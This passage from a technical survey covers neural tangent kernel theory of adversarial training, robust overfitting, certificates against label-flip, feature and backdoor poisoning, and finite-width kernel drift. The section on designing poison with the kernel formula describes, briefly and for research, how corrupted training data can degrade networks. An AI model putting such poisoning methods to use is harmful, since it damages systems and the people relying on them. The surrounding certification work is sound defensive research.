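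Both results cover only the training data. They also guarantee resistance only to the attack used during training, so a network trained on FGSM examples has no guarantee against PGD. Mądry and colleagues observed such networks failing against PGD. Gao and colleagues left open the question of robustness on new data, noting that in practice extra capacity improves it much less than it improves the robust training loss.

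They did prove that robust fitting needs a richer class of models, as measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class that can robustly fit any labels on $n$ well-separated inputs has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, while order $n\log n$ suffices for an ordinary fit. Bubeck and Sellke's law has the same extra factor of $d$.

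### A version that can be solved

In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that, after a certain point in adversarial training, the robust loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on test data, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Stopping early largely prevents it. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, looked for the cause by deriving a closed form for adversarial training.

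The boundary of the attacker's budget is awkward to describe with a differential equation, so they dropped it. Their attacker starts at $x_i$ and climbs the loss for a fixed search time $S$:

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\eta_i(t)\,\big(f_t(x)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_xf_t(x).$$

The learning rate $\eta_i(t)$, instead of the budget, controls the attack's strength. Along this path, the error $f_t(x)-y_i$ grows at a rate of $\eta_i(t)\|\nabla_xf_t(x)\|^2$ times its current value. The squared gradient norm is the value at $(x,x)$ of a second kernel, $\langle\nabla_xf(x),\nabla_xf(x')\rangle$, which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularization kernel. It is built like the NTK, but from gradients with respect to the input.

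They then simplify twice. They freeze the input gradient at its initial value at the clean input, with squared length $g_i=\|\nabla_xf_0(x_i)\|^2$, so that the search multiplies the error by $e^{\eta_i(t)Sg_i}$. They also take the parameter gradient at the clean input instead of the attacked one. The errors on the clean training inputs, $r_t=f_t(X)-y$, now obey

$$\dot r_t=-K\,E(t)\,r_t ,\qquad E(t)=\mathrm{diag}\big(e^{\eta_i(t)Sg_i}\big).$$

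This is ordinary training in which each example's error carries a weight of at least 1. Averaged over initialisations, the infinitely wide network's prediction is

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\big)y,\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^tE(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The only difference from the formula for ordinary training is that the diagonal matrix $\Xi(t)$ has replaced the time $t$.

The formula requires a condition that Fu and Wang do not state. Their proof combines the matrix exponentials for successive times as if the matrices $KE(t)$ at different times commuted. In general, these matrices commute only if the weights in $E(t)$ keep the same ratios throughout training, for example when every $\eta_i$ is constant.

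As $t$ grows, the exponential term vanishes and the prediction tends to $K(x,X)K^{-1}y$, the minimum-norm interpolant that ordinary training reaches. Fu and Wang call this convergence "AT degeneration" and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. On their account, early stopping works because it preserves the effect of $\Xi(t)$. Hou and colleagues proved that, when labels are noisy, the interpolant's adversarial risk grows without limit as data accumulate.

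In the two-point example, suppose the attack doubles the weight of the error on $x_1$ and leaves the weight on $x_2$ unchanged. Early in training, the coefficients of the two kernel functions are in the ratio 2 to $-1$, which puts the decision boundary about 50 degrees from $x_1$ and 10 from $x_2$. The coefficients still tend to 3 and $-3$, so the boundary moves to the midpoint, where ordinary training keeps it throughout.

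If the attack doubles both weights, the boundary never moves and training runs twice as fast. The same happens with any number of examples when the attacker uses one learning rate and all inputs have the same length, because in the infinite-width limit $g_i$ depends only on that length. Then $\Xi(t)$ is a multiple of the identity, and adversarial training produces only functions that ordinary training also passes through.

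### How much the simplifications decide

The return to ordinary training can be shown without the closed form. By the equation for $r_t$, the quantity $r_t^\top K^{-1}r_t$ falls at the rate $2\,r_t^\top E(t)\,r_t$, which is at least $2\|r_t\|^2$ because every weight is at least 1, so the clean errors vanish exponentially. Fu and Wang assume small perturbations at this point and suggest that large ones might prevent the return, but in their simplified equation the return happens for perturbations of any strength.

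Taking parameter gradients at clean inputs restricts the model to combinations of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, and only one such combination fits all the clean labels. Any training procedure that stays in this family and brings the clean errors to zero must therefore end at the ordinary interpolant. Real adversarial training also adds functions $K(\cdot,x_i')$ centred on attacked inputs, which let the model fit the labels while becoming flatter around each training input.

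Dropping the perturbation budget also matters, though less. The simplified search moves at a speed proportional to the error, so it does not move a perfectly fitted example, whereas a real attacker can still use the whole budget on it. Keeping the perturbation's length fixed in the simplified model would require $\eta_i(t)$ to grow without limit as the error shrinks, which the theory excludes. Even then, the model would end at the same interpolant, because it would still be limited to the clean kernel functions.

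Fu and Wang justify the clean gradients with a theorem in which the input dimension goes to infinity along with the widths. A typical input has length $\sqrt d$ in their scaling, and their assumptions bound the perturbation's length. The perturbation therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input, and so does its effect on a smooth kernel. A fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget allows perturbations whose length grows as $\sqrt d$, so they need not shrink relative to the input.

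At a fixed dimension the approximation can be poor. For the two-layer ReLU network with only the hidden layer trained, rotating an input by 0.03 radians moves its tangent features by about 14 per cent of their length. The theorem requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU. It also assumes that the accumulated errors on attacked inputs stay bounded over a finite training period. Ordinary training under squared loss meets this condition automatically.

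A perturbation of relative size $1/\sqrt d$ still changes the output in this limit because the random initial function is so sensitive to its input, the same sensitivity that Wang and colleagues exploit. With mirrored initialisation that function is zero, so every $g_i$ is zero and $\Xi(t)=tI$. Under the formula, adversarial training then has no effect at any time. The formula therefore describes how adversarial training interacts with the random initial function, and leaves out any robustness that a network acquires by fitting attacked inputs.

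### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang also turned the formula into a training method, Adv-NTK. They build the kernel predictor from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and treat the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ as 100,000 free parameters, one for each image-class pair. They tune these parameters by gradient descent on PGD-attacked versions of 2,000 other images.

They compared it with plain NTK regression and with adversarially trained finite networks, each using all 12,000 images. The finite fully connected networks (MLPs) had width 512, the convolutional ones (CNNs) had 256 channels, and all trained for 20,000 steps. The table gives selected robust test accuracies under ten-step PGD, in per cent and averaged over three runs. The CNN depths count convolutional layers.

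| Architecture | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Adversarial training | Plain NTK | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 3 layers | 4/255 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| MLP, 3 layers | 8/255 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| MLP, 10 layers | 4/255 | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| CNN, 4 layers | 4/255 | 19.3 | 6.2 | 31.0 |
| CNN, 4 layers | 8/255 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 25.6 |
| CNN, 10 layers | 4/255 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 |

Adv-NTK clearly beats plain NTK regression, and at several depths it also beats the finite networks. But the 10-layer finite networks score exactly 10 per cent in every run, the same as a network that puts every image in one class. These networks had failed to train, so beating them is only weak evidence for Adv-NTK.

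On SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, the convolutional baseline did train. With three convolutional layers and a budget of 4/255, adversarial training reached 57.1 per cent, compared with 22.8 for Adv-NTK and 7.2 for plain NTK. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK matched or beat many of the networks at the end of training, but not their best checkpoints from during training. Fu and Wang attribute this to extra robustness from the nonlinearity of finite networks.

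All these accuracies are low. At a budget of 8/255, Adv-NTK's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.8 per cent. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 on the full 50,000-image dataset reached 45.8 per cent under PGD at the same budget.

The results are also weak evidence for the theory of degeneration. Adv-NTK chooses the entries of $\Xi$ by attacking held-out images, whereas in the theory the training process determines them. Its success shows that the family of predictors contains fairly robust members, but not that adversarial training ever produces them. Fu and Wang also did not compare Adv-NTK with a kernel predictor that has one shared stopping time, tuned on the same held-out images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the 100,000 parameters and how much from stopping early.

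One comparison in the table is evidence against a full return to ordinary training. After 20,000 steps, the three-layer MLP still had three times the robust accuracy of the plain NTK predictor. Longer training might have closed the gap, but in the robust overfitting that Fu and Wang observed, robust accuracy declined slowly from its peak and stayed well above the level of ordinary training.

### Other explanations of robust overfitting

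In robust overfitting, the robust training loss keeps falling, which also fits badly with degeneration. A network that returned to the ordinary interpolant should become easier to attack on its training inputs as well as on new ones.

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, reach an endpoint that matches this pattern better. They add a ridge penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ to the average adversarial loss and let both $\lambda$ and the $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ become small. To first order, the worst attack raises the error at $x_i$ from $|y_i-f(x_i)|$ to $|y_i-f(x_i)|+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$. Once $f$ fits the labels, what remains to minimise is

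$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2+\lambda\|f\|^2 ,$$

so the outcome depends on how $\lambda$ compares with $\varepsilon^2$.

If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ but still much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the norm penalty dominates and the solution is close to the ordinary interpolant. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$, the gradient penalty dominates, and the solution fits every label while being almost flat at every training input. This makes it robust at the training inputs but fragile elsewhere, because it has to change more steeply between them to fit the labels. For example, the cubic that joins two points and is flat at both is 1.5 times as steep halfway as the straight line between them.

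For two nearby training inputs and a linear target, Zhang and Li prove that too small a ridge gives a larger error and a larger Lipschitz constant than ordinary interpolation, while a ridge of order $\varepsilon^2$ reduces both. For general kernels and noiseless labels, they prove only that too small a ridge increases the Lipschitz constant. Weakly regularised adversarial training therefore ends up worse than ordinary training, whereas in Fu and Wang's model it ends up the same. The results differ because Zhang and Li keep the kernel functions at attacked inputs.

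Early stopping can replace the ridge penalty. Zhang and Li ran adversarial gradient descent without a penalty on 50 noiseless examples in three dimensions, using a Gaussian kernel. The test error fell from 0.238 after 10 iterations to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The fitted function's steepest slope at any test input also fell and then rose, ending 24 per cent above its lowest value. A related experiment on MNIST, with random noise instead of attacks, only partly matched the predictions. Very small ridge penalties did somewhat worse than the best one, as predicted, but still beat ordinary regression. Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems caused the mismatch.

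Their theory assumes that the kernel's features vary smoothly with the input. It therefore does not cover the ReLU networks discussed so far, whose tangent features are not smooth in the input when the hidden layer is trained. It does apply to the Gaussian and quadratic kernels in the experiments, and it suits networks with smooth activations better than ReLU networks.

In 2022, Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard studied how model size, rather than training time, affects adversarial training for regression on random features, where only the output layer learns. According to Fu and Wang's summary, robust performance follows a double-descent pattern, with the error falling, rising and then falling again as the model grows. This can explain why one fully trained model is less robust than another of a different size, but not how a single model gains and then loses robustness during training.

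Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, leave the kernel regime. They study a two-layer convolutional network trained adversarially on structured data, and prove that it passes through three stages and converges to what they call robust memorisation, in which it classifies clean test images well but is robust only around its training images. As Fu and Wang describe it, the network gradually memorises the random noise peculiar to each training example, which does not help on new attacked inputs. Fu and Wang object that the proof covers only shallow networks and does not explain why a network should lose robustness it already had. Still, a network that memorises in this way can keep lowering its robust training loss without becoming more robust on test data, which is inconsistent with the degeneration account.

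## Proving that corrupted training data cannot change a prediction

Adversarial training prepares a network for altered inputs, but it assumes that the labels and the original training data are correct. Guarantees are much harder to obtain if an attacker can corrupt either, because each possible corruption leads to a different trained network. With 1,000 training examples, there are more than eight trillion ways to flip five labels, so retraining the network for each is infeasible.

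In the kernel regime, a formula can replace retraining. The remaining optimisation problem is to find the corruption within the budget that moves a prediction furthest towards the other class. If that corruption leaves the predicted class unchanged, the prediction is certified. A certification method is exact if it certifies every safe prediction. Other methods use a relaxation, which gives the attacker more freedom than any real attacker has, so they never certify an unsafe prediction but can fail to certify a safe one.

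### Flipped labels in kernel regression

The prediction of kernel regression is linear in the labels, $f(x)=\sum_j c_j(x)\,y_j$, with weights that do not depend on the labels. With two classes, flipping label $j$ lowers the prediction by twice that label's contribution, $a_j=c_j(x)\,y_j$. The effects of several flips add up, so if $f(x)$ is positive, the $r$ flips that lower it most are those of the labels with the $r$ largest contributions, which can be found by sorting.

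For example, if five training labels contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and $-0.05$ to a prediction, the prediction is 0.85. Flipping the first label lowers it the most, to 0.25. Flipping the second as well lowers it to $-0.25$, which changes the class. The prediction is therefore certified against any one flip but not two, and this certificate is exact.

The argument assumes that the ridge is fixed. If the user chooses it by cross-validation on the same labels, an attacker may be able to influence that choice. The argument also covers early stopping at a fixed time, because the prediction is still linear in the labels.

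The number of label flips needed to change a prediction depends on how evenly the training labels contribute to it. At a training input, the ridgeless solution gives that input's own label a weight of 1 and every other label a weight of 0, so flipping that one label changes the prediction. A very large ridge makes each weight approximately $K(x,x_j)/\lambda$, which turns the prediction into a similarity-weighted vote among the training labels. If 1,000 examples have equal weight and 600 of them support the prediction, an attacker must flip at least 100 labels to change it.

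### Support vector machines and LabelCert

Wide networks trained with the hinge loss correspond to a soft-margin SVM with the NTK as its kernel. The SVM's prediction, $f(x)=\sum_j y_j\alpha_jK(x,x_j)$, is also a weighted sum of labels, but the coefficients $\alpha_j$ depend on the labels. Flipping one label can change all of them, so sorting no longer finds the worst attack.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this problem with a method called LabelCert. They use the fact that training an SVM is a convex problem. Coefficients solve it if and only if every training example satisfies one of three conditions:

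$$\alpha_i=0,\ y_if(x_i)\ge1;\qquad 0<\alpha_i<C,\ y_if(x_i)=1;\qquad \alpha_i=C,\ y_if(x_i)\le1 .$$

These conditions replace the training procedure by ensuring that the coefficients are the ones the SVM would learn from the corrupted labels. A solver can then search over labels and coefficients together for the combination that most reduces the margin at the test input.

This problem is still difficult because it contains products of unknowns, such as a corrupted label $\tilde y_i$ times its coefficient $\alpha_i$. Because the label is $+1$ or $-1$ and the coefficient lies between 0 and $C$, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable $z_i$ to equal $\alpha_i$ when the label is $+1$ and $-\alpha_i$ when it is $-1$. Binary variables encode the choice between the conditions. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve to provable optimality. None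 of these steps is an approximation, so LabelCert is exact for the SVM.

With $n$ labelled examples, the program has $3n$ such binary variables, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with their number. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) notes that the method handles only a few hundred labelled examples in practice.

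### What LabelCert shows about graph networks

Graph neural networks suit this limit. They classify each node of a graph by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and they often learn from very few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested several of these models on a two-class part of Cora-ML, a citation network whose nodes are machine learning papers and whose links are citations, with only 20 labelled nodes.

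They computed two kinds of certificate. In the sample-wise certificate, the attacker can choose new flips for every test node. The collective certificate is more realistic because the attacker must use a single set of flips to change as many predictions as possible. With four flips, the sample-wise certificate guaranteed no predictions on this dataset, while collective certificates still guaranteed more than 40 per cent for the graph networks shown.

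The table gives a lower bound on the percentage of predictions that stay the same under any single set of flips, averaged over five random seeds. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages features over neighbours in each layer, and SGC is the same network without nonlinear activations. APPNP spreads predictions through the graph with a version of PageRank, GraphSAGE and GIN add up neighbours' features, and the MLP ignores the graph.

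| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| GIN | 81.6 | 61.6 | 44.8 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The MLP is clearly the weakest after one flip. Most differences between the graph networks are small compared with the standard deviations across seeds, which range from about 3 to 12 percentage points, and the ranking changes from one dataset to another. The networks differ more in the sample-wise results. After one flip, certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and provably robust, was 79.1 per cent for APPNP, 52.8 per cent for GraphSAGE and 22.7 per cent for the MLP.

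SGC, which is GCN without the nonlinear activation, ranked above GCN on every dataset, so removing the activation did not harm robustness and may have improved it. Adding layers to networks with skip connections had little effect on robustness or reduced it. Denser graphs, and graphs in which nodes of the same class are more often linked, gave better certificates against small and medium attack budgets but not against large ones.

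Collective robustness often stops falling at intermediate budgets. For SGC on Cora-ML, raising the budget from one flip to two lowered it by 25.6 percentage points, but raising it from four to five lowered it by only 0.8. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain this plateau. Graph structure alone cannot be the cause, because an MLP showed a similar plateau on synthetic data. One possible reason is that a few flips can push nearly every node into the same class. In a balanced two-class problem, this changes about half of the predictions, and changing the other half would take many more flips.

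### Corrupted features and backdoors

If the attacker corrupts features instead of labels, the labels in the SVM problem stay fixed but the kernel changes. Gosch and colleagues had already developed QPCert, a certificate for this case, and LabelCert builds on it. QPCert also replaces training with the SVM's optimality conditions, and then has to account for every kernel matrix the attacker could produce.

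It does so by bounding each kernel entry separately. If the attacker can change every coordinate of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ by up to $\delta$, their inner product changes by at most

$$\delta\,\|x\|_1+\delta\,\|x'\|_1+\delta^2d .$$

Gosch and colleagues used text embeddings with 384 coordinates for Cora-ML. For two random unit vectors with that many coordinates, a budget of $\delta=0.01$ gives a bound of about 0.35. Putting such bounds into the NTK formula gives lower and upper limits for each kernel entry. The program then treats each product of a coefficient and a kernel entry as a free variable between the corresponding limits.

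This last step makes QPCert a relaxation. Corrupting one input changes all the entries in a row of the kernel matrix together, but the program can set each entry to its worst value independently. A positive result still proves that the SVM's prediction cannot change, but a negative result is inconclusive because the worst matrix in the program may not correspond to any real corruption. When Gosch and colleagues attacked the SVM directly, by following gradients through its training, the certificates were close to the attack's results for small budgets but well below them for larger ones.

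QPCert also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to a test input to cause an error. The test input is therefore also uncertain, so the limits on its kernel values are wider.

In one experiment the attacker could corrupt every labelled node. A certificate that allows arbitrary changes to corrupted examples can guarantee nothing here, but QPCert assumes a limit on the size of each change and still certified many predictions. All the graph networks again did better than the MLP. When the attacker could corrupt only unlabelled nodes, the MLP was unaffected because it never trains on them. Even so, nearly all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for small and medium budgets on Cora-ML, partly because they were more accurate on clean data.

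On synthetic graphs, more links between nodes improved certified accuracy when the perturbations were small but reduced it considerably when they were large. Averaging over neighbours probably dilutes small perturbations, whereas large ones spread along the links. GIN and GraphSAGE, which add up neighbours' features without averaging them, had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks.

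Such comparisons are less reliable with QPCert than with LabelCert, because a network can score badly if it is fragile or if its certificate is loose. Gosch and colleagues suspect that SGC's good results are partly due to tighter kernel limits. They prove that each limit is attainable for networks with linear activations, although not all at once. SGC also does well under LabelCert, which does not have this looseness, so its advantage is probably real for flipped labels.

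### When sorting is enough for an SVM

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made label certificates fast enough for ordinary image datasets. Their method, ScaLabelCert, applies the sorting argument to kernel regression and extends it to SVMs with a small enough $C$:

$$C\,\max_i\sum_{j}|K(x_i,x_j)|\le1 .$$

No coefficient exceeds $C$, so under this condition no training output can exceed 1 in absolute value. Every example then has a margin of at most 1, whatever the labels are, so by the optimality conditions above, setting every coefficient to $C$ solves the training problem. The prediction becomes $C\sum_j y_jK(x,x_j)$, so flipping a label changes only that example's term. Sorting these terms therefore gives an exact certificate in $O(n\log n)$ time. In the two-point example from earlier sections, each row of the kernel matrix sums to $2/3$, so the condition holds for $C\le1.5$.

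With more than two classes, the method calculates how many label flips would put each competing class ahead of the predicted one. Relabelling an example from the predicted class to the competing class counts twice towards closing the gap, because it lowers one score and raises the other. The smallest of these flip counts gives the exact certificate. It does not matter if a third class takes the lead first, because the prediction has then already changed.

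This speed requires a very simple model. With such a small $C$, the SVM no longer adjusts its coefficients to the data and only takes a similarity-weighted vote of the labels. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also started from features that another network had learned from unlabelled images, which the attacker could not alter. They fed these features into an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. The NTK of that network is essentially the ordinary inner product of the features, so the model assigns an image to the class whose training features have the largest total inner product with the image's own. They report that accuracy remains competitive with that at larger values of $C$, but much of this accuracy comes from the good features.

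For this model, some CIFAR-10 predictions were certified against up to about 1,000 label flips, or 2 per cent of the training labels. An earlier method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, which uses an ensemble of networks, certified no prediction against more than 500 flips.

### Ensembles with fewer partitions

Levine and Feizi's method splits the training data into partitions, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Because each example belongs to only one partition, a flipped label can affect only one classifier. The standard certificate treats the classifiers as black boxes and assumes that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner. An attacker has to change four votes to change the prediction, so the certificate guarantees the prediction against up to three flips. The usual way to get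 stronger certificates is to use more partitions, sometimes thousands, each with its own network to train.

EnsembleCert, also by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, accounts for how robust each classifier is. If changing each of the eight winning votes in the example takes at least 20 flips, an attacker who must change four of them needs at least 80, and the certificate covers 79. When classifiers differ in how many flips they need, finding the fewest flips that change the ensemble's prediction is a knapsack problem, which the method solves in polynomial time. With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert gives only lower and upper bounds on the flips needed to force a particular class. The ensemble certificate is then, strictly speaking, a relaxation, although the bounds nearly coincided in the experiments.

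On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression and a ridge of 100, the median number of certified flips among correctly classified test images was 219 with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a gain of up to 26.5 per cent over the black-box certificate with 1,000 partitions. The difference was larger on MNIST with a ridge of 0.1, where 12 partitions gave 356 flips and 1,200 gave 82.

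These results depend on a strong ridge. With a weak ridge of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. A weakly regularised classifier can change its prediction after very few label flips, so the black-box assumption is nearly true and only adding partitions helps. A strongly regularised classifier bases each prediction on many training labels, and splitting the data leaves fewer labels behind each vote. In several experiments, a single regularised model trained on all the data had better certificates than any ensemble of such models.

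### What the certificates mean for a finite network

LabelCert, QPCert and ScaLabelCert all certify a kernel model, and their reported certified accuracies come from solving that model instead of training finite-width networks. For finite-width networks, Sabanayagam et al. and Gosch et al. cite a bound on the gap between the network's output and the SVM's. With high probability, the gap is at most of order $(\ln m)/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest layer.

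A certificate carries over to the network if the SVM's margin under the worst corruption is larger than this gap. The constant in the bound is not specified, so this condition cannot be checked for a particular network. The bound also shrinks slowly, by only about sixteenfold when the layers widen from 1,000 to a million neurons. A certificate that is exact for the SVM is therefore not exact for a finite network, and it isn't a proof unless the constant is known.

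The gap also depends on how training penalises the weights, and it must be small for every corrupted training set that the certificate covers. Keeping it small is easier for flipped labels than for corrupted features, because flipping labels leaves the inputs, and hence the initial kernel, unchanged.

### Certifying finite networks directly

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses the training of a real network directly, without using the kernel. For each parameter, the method keeps an interval containing every value the parameter could reach under any allowed corruption. At each training step, it bounds the possible gradients and widens the intervals to match. If every network within the final intervals assigns a test input to the same class, the method certifies that no allowed corruption can change that prediction.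 The certificate is valid for a finite network of any width, with a given initialisation and order of training examples.

However, the intervals can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and is trained with steps of 0.1 to match a label $y$ that the attacker can place anywhere in a range of length 1. Each step sets $w$ to $0.9w+0.1y$, so the values it can reach span less than 1 however long training lasts. The interval method bounds the gradient $w-y$ separately from $w$, ignoring that the gradient depends on $w$, so each step multiplies the interval's length by 1.1 instead of 0.9 and then adds 0.1 for the uncertain label. After 50 steps the interval is about 116 long.

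Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Sosnin and colleagues obtained some by fine-tuning only the last part of a network that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal. On MNIST, their interval method never beat an ensemble of 3,000 networks with black-box certificates, although it trains only one network. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared it with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10 features, ScaLabelCert certified far more predictions. However, the interval method's guarantee was for a finite linear model trained for two epochs, while ScaLabelCert's was for an idealised infinite network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used the interval method inside EnsembleCert, with small numbers of finite linear classifiers, and still improved on the black-box certificate.

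Finite training can be certified exactly, but so far only for tiny problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write every gradient step of the training run into one large optimisation problem. They tested this on linear models with at most a few hundred training examples. With 100 points from a synthetic two-class dataset, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels, but not for six. On the same small tasks, interval methods certified nothing.

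Other work certifies much larger systems without describing how training responds to each corruption. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) bounds how many training examples an attacker must corrupt to make a language model produce a particular harmful output. For outputs of 20 or more tokens, it reports certifying more than 90 per cent of cases against nine corrupted examples.

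### Using the formula to design poison

An attacker can use the kernel formula too. In 2021, Chia-Hung Yuan and Shan-Hung Wu used it to design small changes to training images that make a network perform poorly on clean test images. The attacker uses the kernel's prediction in place of the trained network's, and so can improve the poison by gradient steps without retraining a network. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* classes the method as a clean-label, black-box attack, meaning that it doesn't change the labels or need access to the victim's network. The poisoned data also lowered the test accuracy of ordinary finite networks, including architectures not used to design it. Vijay Lingam and colleagues later used the NTK in a similar way to choose which labels to flip in graph data.

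The transfer of attacks from the kernel to finite networks suggests that the kernel partly captures how those networks respond to corrupted data. It is weaker evidence that the certificates hold for finite networks, because a certificate requires every corruption within the budget to fail, while an attack needs only one to succeed.

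## Where the kernel approximation fails for finite deep networks

The certificates for poisoned data hold for a kernel model, and they apply to a real network only to the extent that its kernel stays fixed during training. This requires a network much wider than it is deep, small gradient steps and the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling of the output. Networks in ordinary use often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

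### Drift at finite width

A very small model shows how fast the kernel moves. Take a two-layer network with a linear activation and a single training input, $x=1$, with label $y$. Its output and its kernel are

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_rv_r,\qquad K=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big(a_r^2+v_r^2\big).$$

With standard Gaussian weights, $K$ starts close to 2. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the chain rule gives

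$$\dot f=-K\,(f-y),\qquad \dot K=-\frac{4f}{m}\,(f-y),$$

so $K^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant. If the output starts at 0 and the label is 1, the kernel ends at $\sqrt{4+4/m}$. It grows by about 5 per cent at width 10 and by 0.05 per cent at width 1,000.

Two equations are enough here because the kernel's rate of change depends only on $f$. In a deep nonlinear network, that rate involves a new function of three inputs, whose own rate of change involves a function of four inputs, and so on. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, wrote this out as an infinite system of equations:

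$$\frac{d}{dt}K^{(r)}(x_1,\dots,x_r)=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K^{(r+1)}(x_1,\dots,x_r,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),\qquad r\ge2 .$$

Here $K^{(2)}$ is the empirical NTK, and the factor $1/n$ comes from averaging the loss over examples. For smooth activations, they prove that $K^{(r)}$ is at most of order $m^{1-r/2}$, up to logarithms, over a limited training time. This bound alone would allow the NTK to drift at a rate of $m^{-1/2}$. But the leading part of $K^{(3)}$ is zero at initialisation, so $K^{(3)}$ starts at order $1/m$, and $K^{(4)}$, which makes it grow, is also of order $1/m$. The NTK therefore drifts at a rate of at most order $(1+t)/m$. This explains the $1/m$ that Lee, Xiao and colleagues had measured.

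Holding $K^{(p)}$ constant closes the system. With $p=2$ this is the ordinary fixed-kernel theory, and Huang and Yau show that it describes training up to convergence if the width $m$ is much larger than $n^{7/2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Letting the NTK change and holding $K^{(3)}$ constant lowers the threshold to $n^3$. For $n=1{,}000$, the two thresholds are about $3\times10^{10}$ and $10^9$. The results treat depth as a constant and assume that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent.

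A short hierarchy of higher-order kernels does not seem to be enough at practical widths. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the higher-order counterparts of the NTK also change significantly when convolutional networks learn to classify images. Freezing them at their initial values did not reproduce the networks' performance.

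Finite-width theory is better at the more modest task of predicting how the NTK's values vary between random networks. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) uses these diagrams, a bookkeeping method from physics, to compute the first correction to the infinite-width statistics. The results matched sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

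### Depth divided by width

The infinite-width limit holds depth fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked what happens when both are large. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ weight layers of width $m$ and He initialisation, they proved that at any input $x$

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[K(x,x)^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[K(x,x)\big]^2}\asymp e^{5L/m},$$

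where $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. A ratio of 1 would mean that every random network has the same kernel value.

The exponent comes from the random fluctuation that each layer adds. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/m$. After $L$ layers, the product of these factors has a second moment of $(1+5/m)^L\approx e^{5L/m}$, and $K(x,x)$ is a sum of such products. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/\text{width}$ over the layers replaces $L/m$. For example, one layer of width 10 contributes as much to the exponent as a hundred layers of width 1,000.

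The kernel's movement also depends on the ratio of depth $L$ to width $m$. After one gradient step on the single example $x$, the average relative change in $K(x,x)$ is of order $(L^2/md)\,e^{5L/m}$ times the step size, where $d$ is the input dimension. This change shrinks as $1/m$ when depth and dimension are fixed, but does not shrink when depth, width and dimension grow in proportion.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replaced the unspecified constants with an exact formula for the limit in which $L$ and $m$ grow together. For a 10-layer network of width 1,000 and inputs with 1,000 coordinates, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.02, so the kernel value has a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of its mean. With 100 layers, the ratio is 1.26 and the standard deviation is 51 per cent of the mean. With 1,000 layers, the ratio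 is 23 and the standard deviation is nearly five times the mean. Two 100-layer networks of this width can therefore have quite different kernels even if they are initialized from the same distribution and trained on the same data. Simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500 agreed with the formula.

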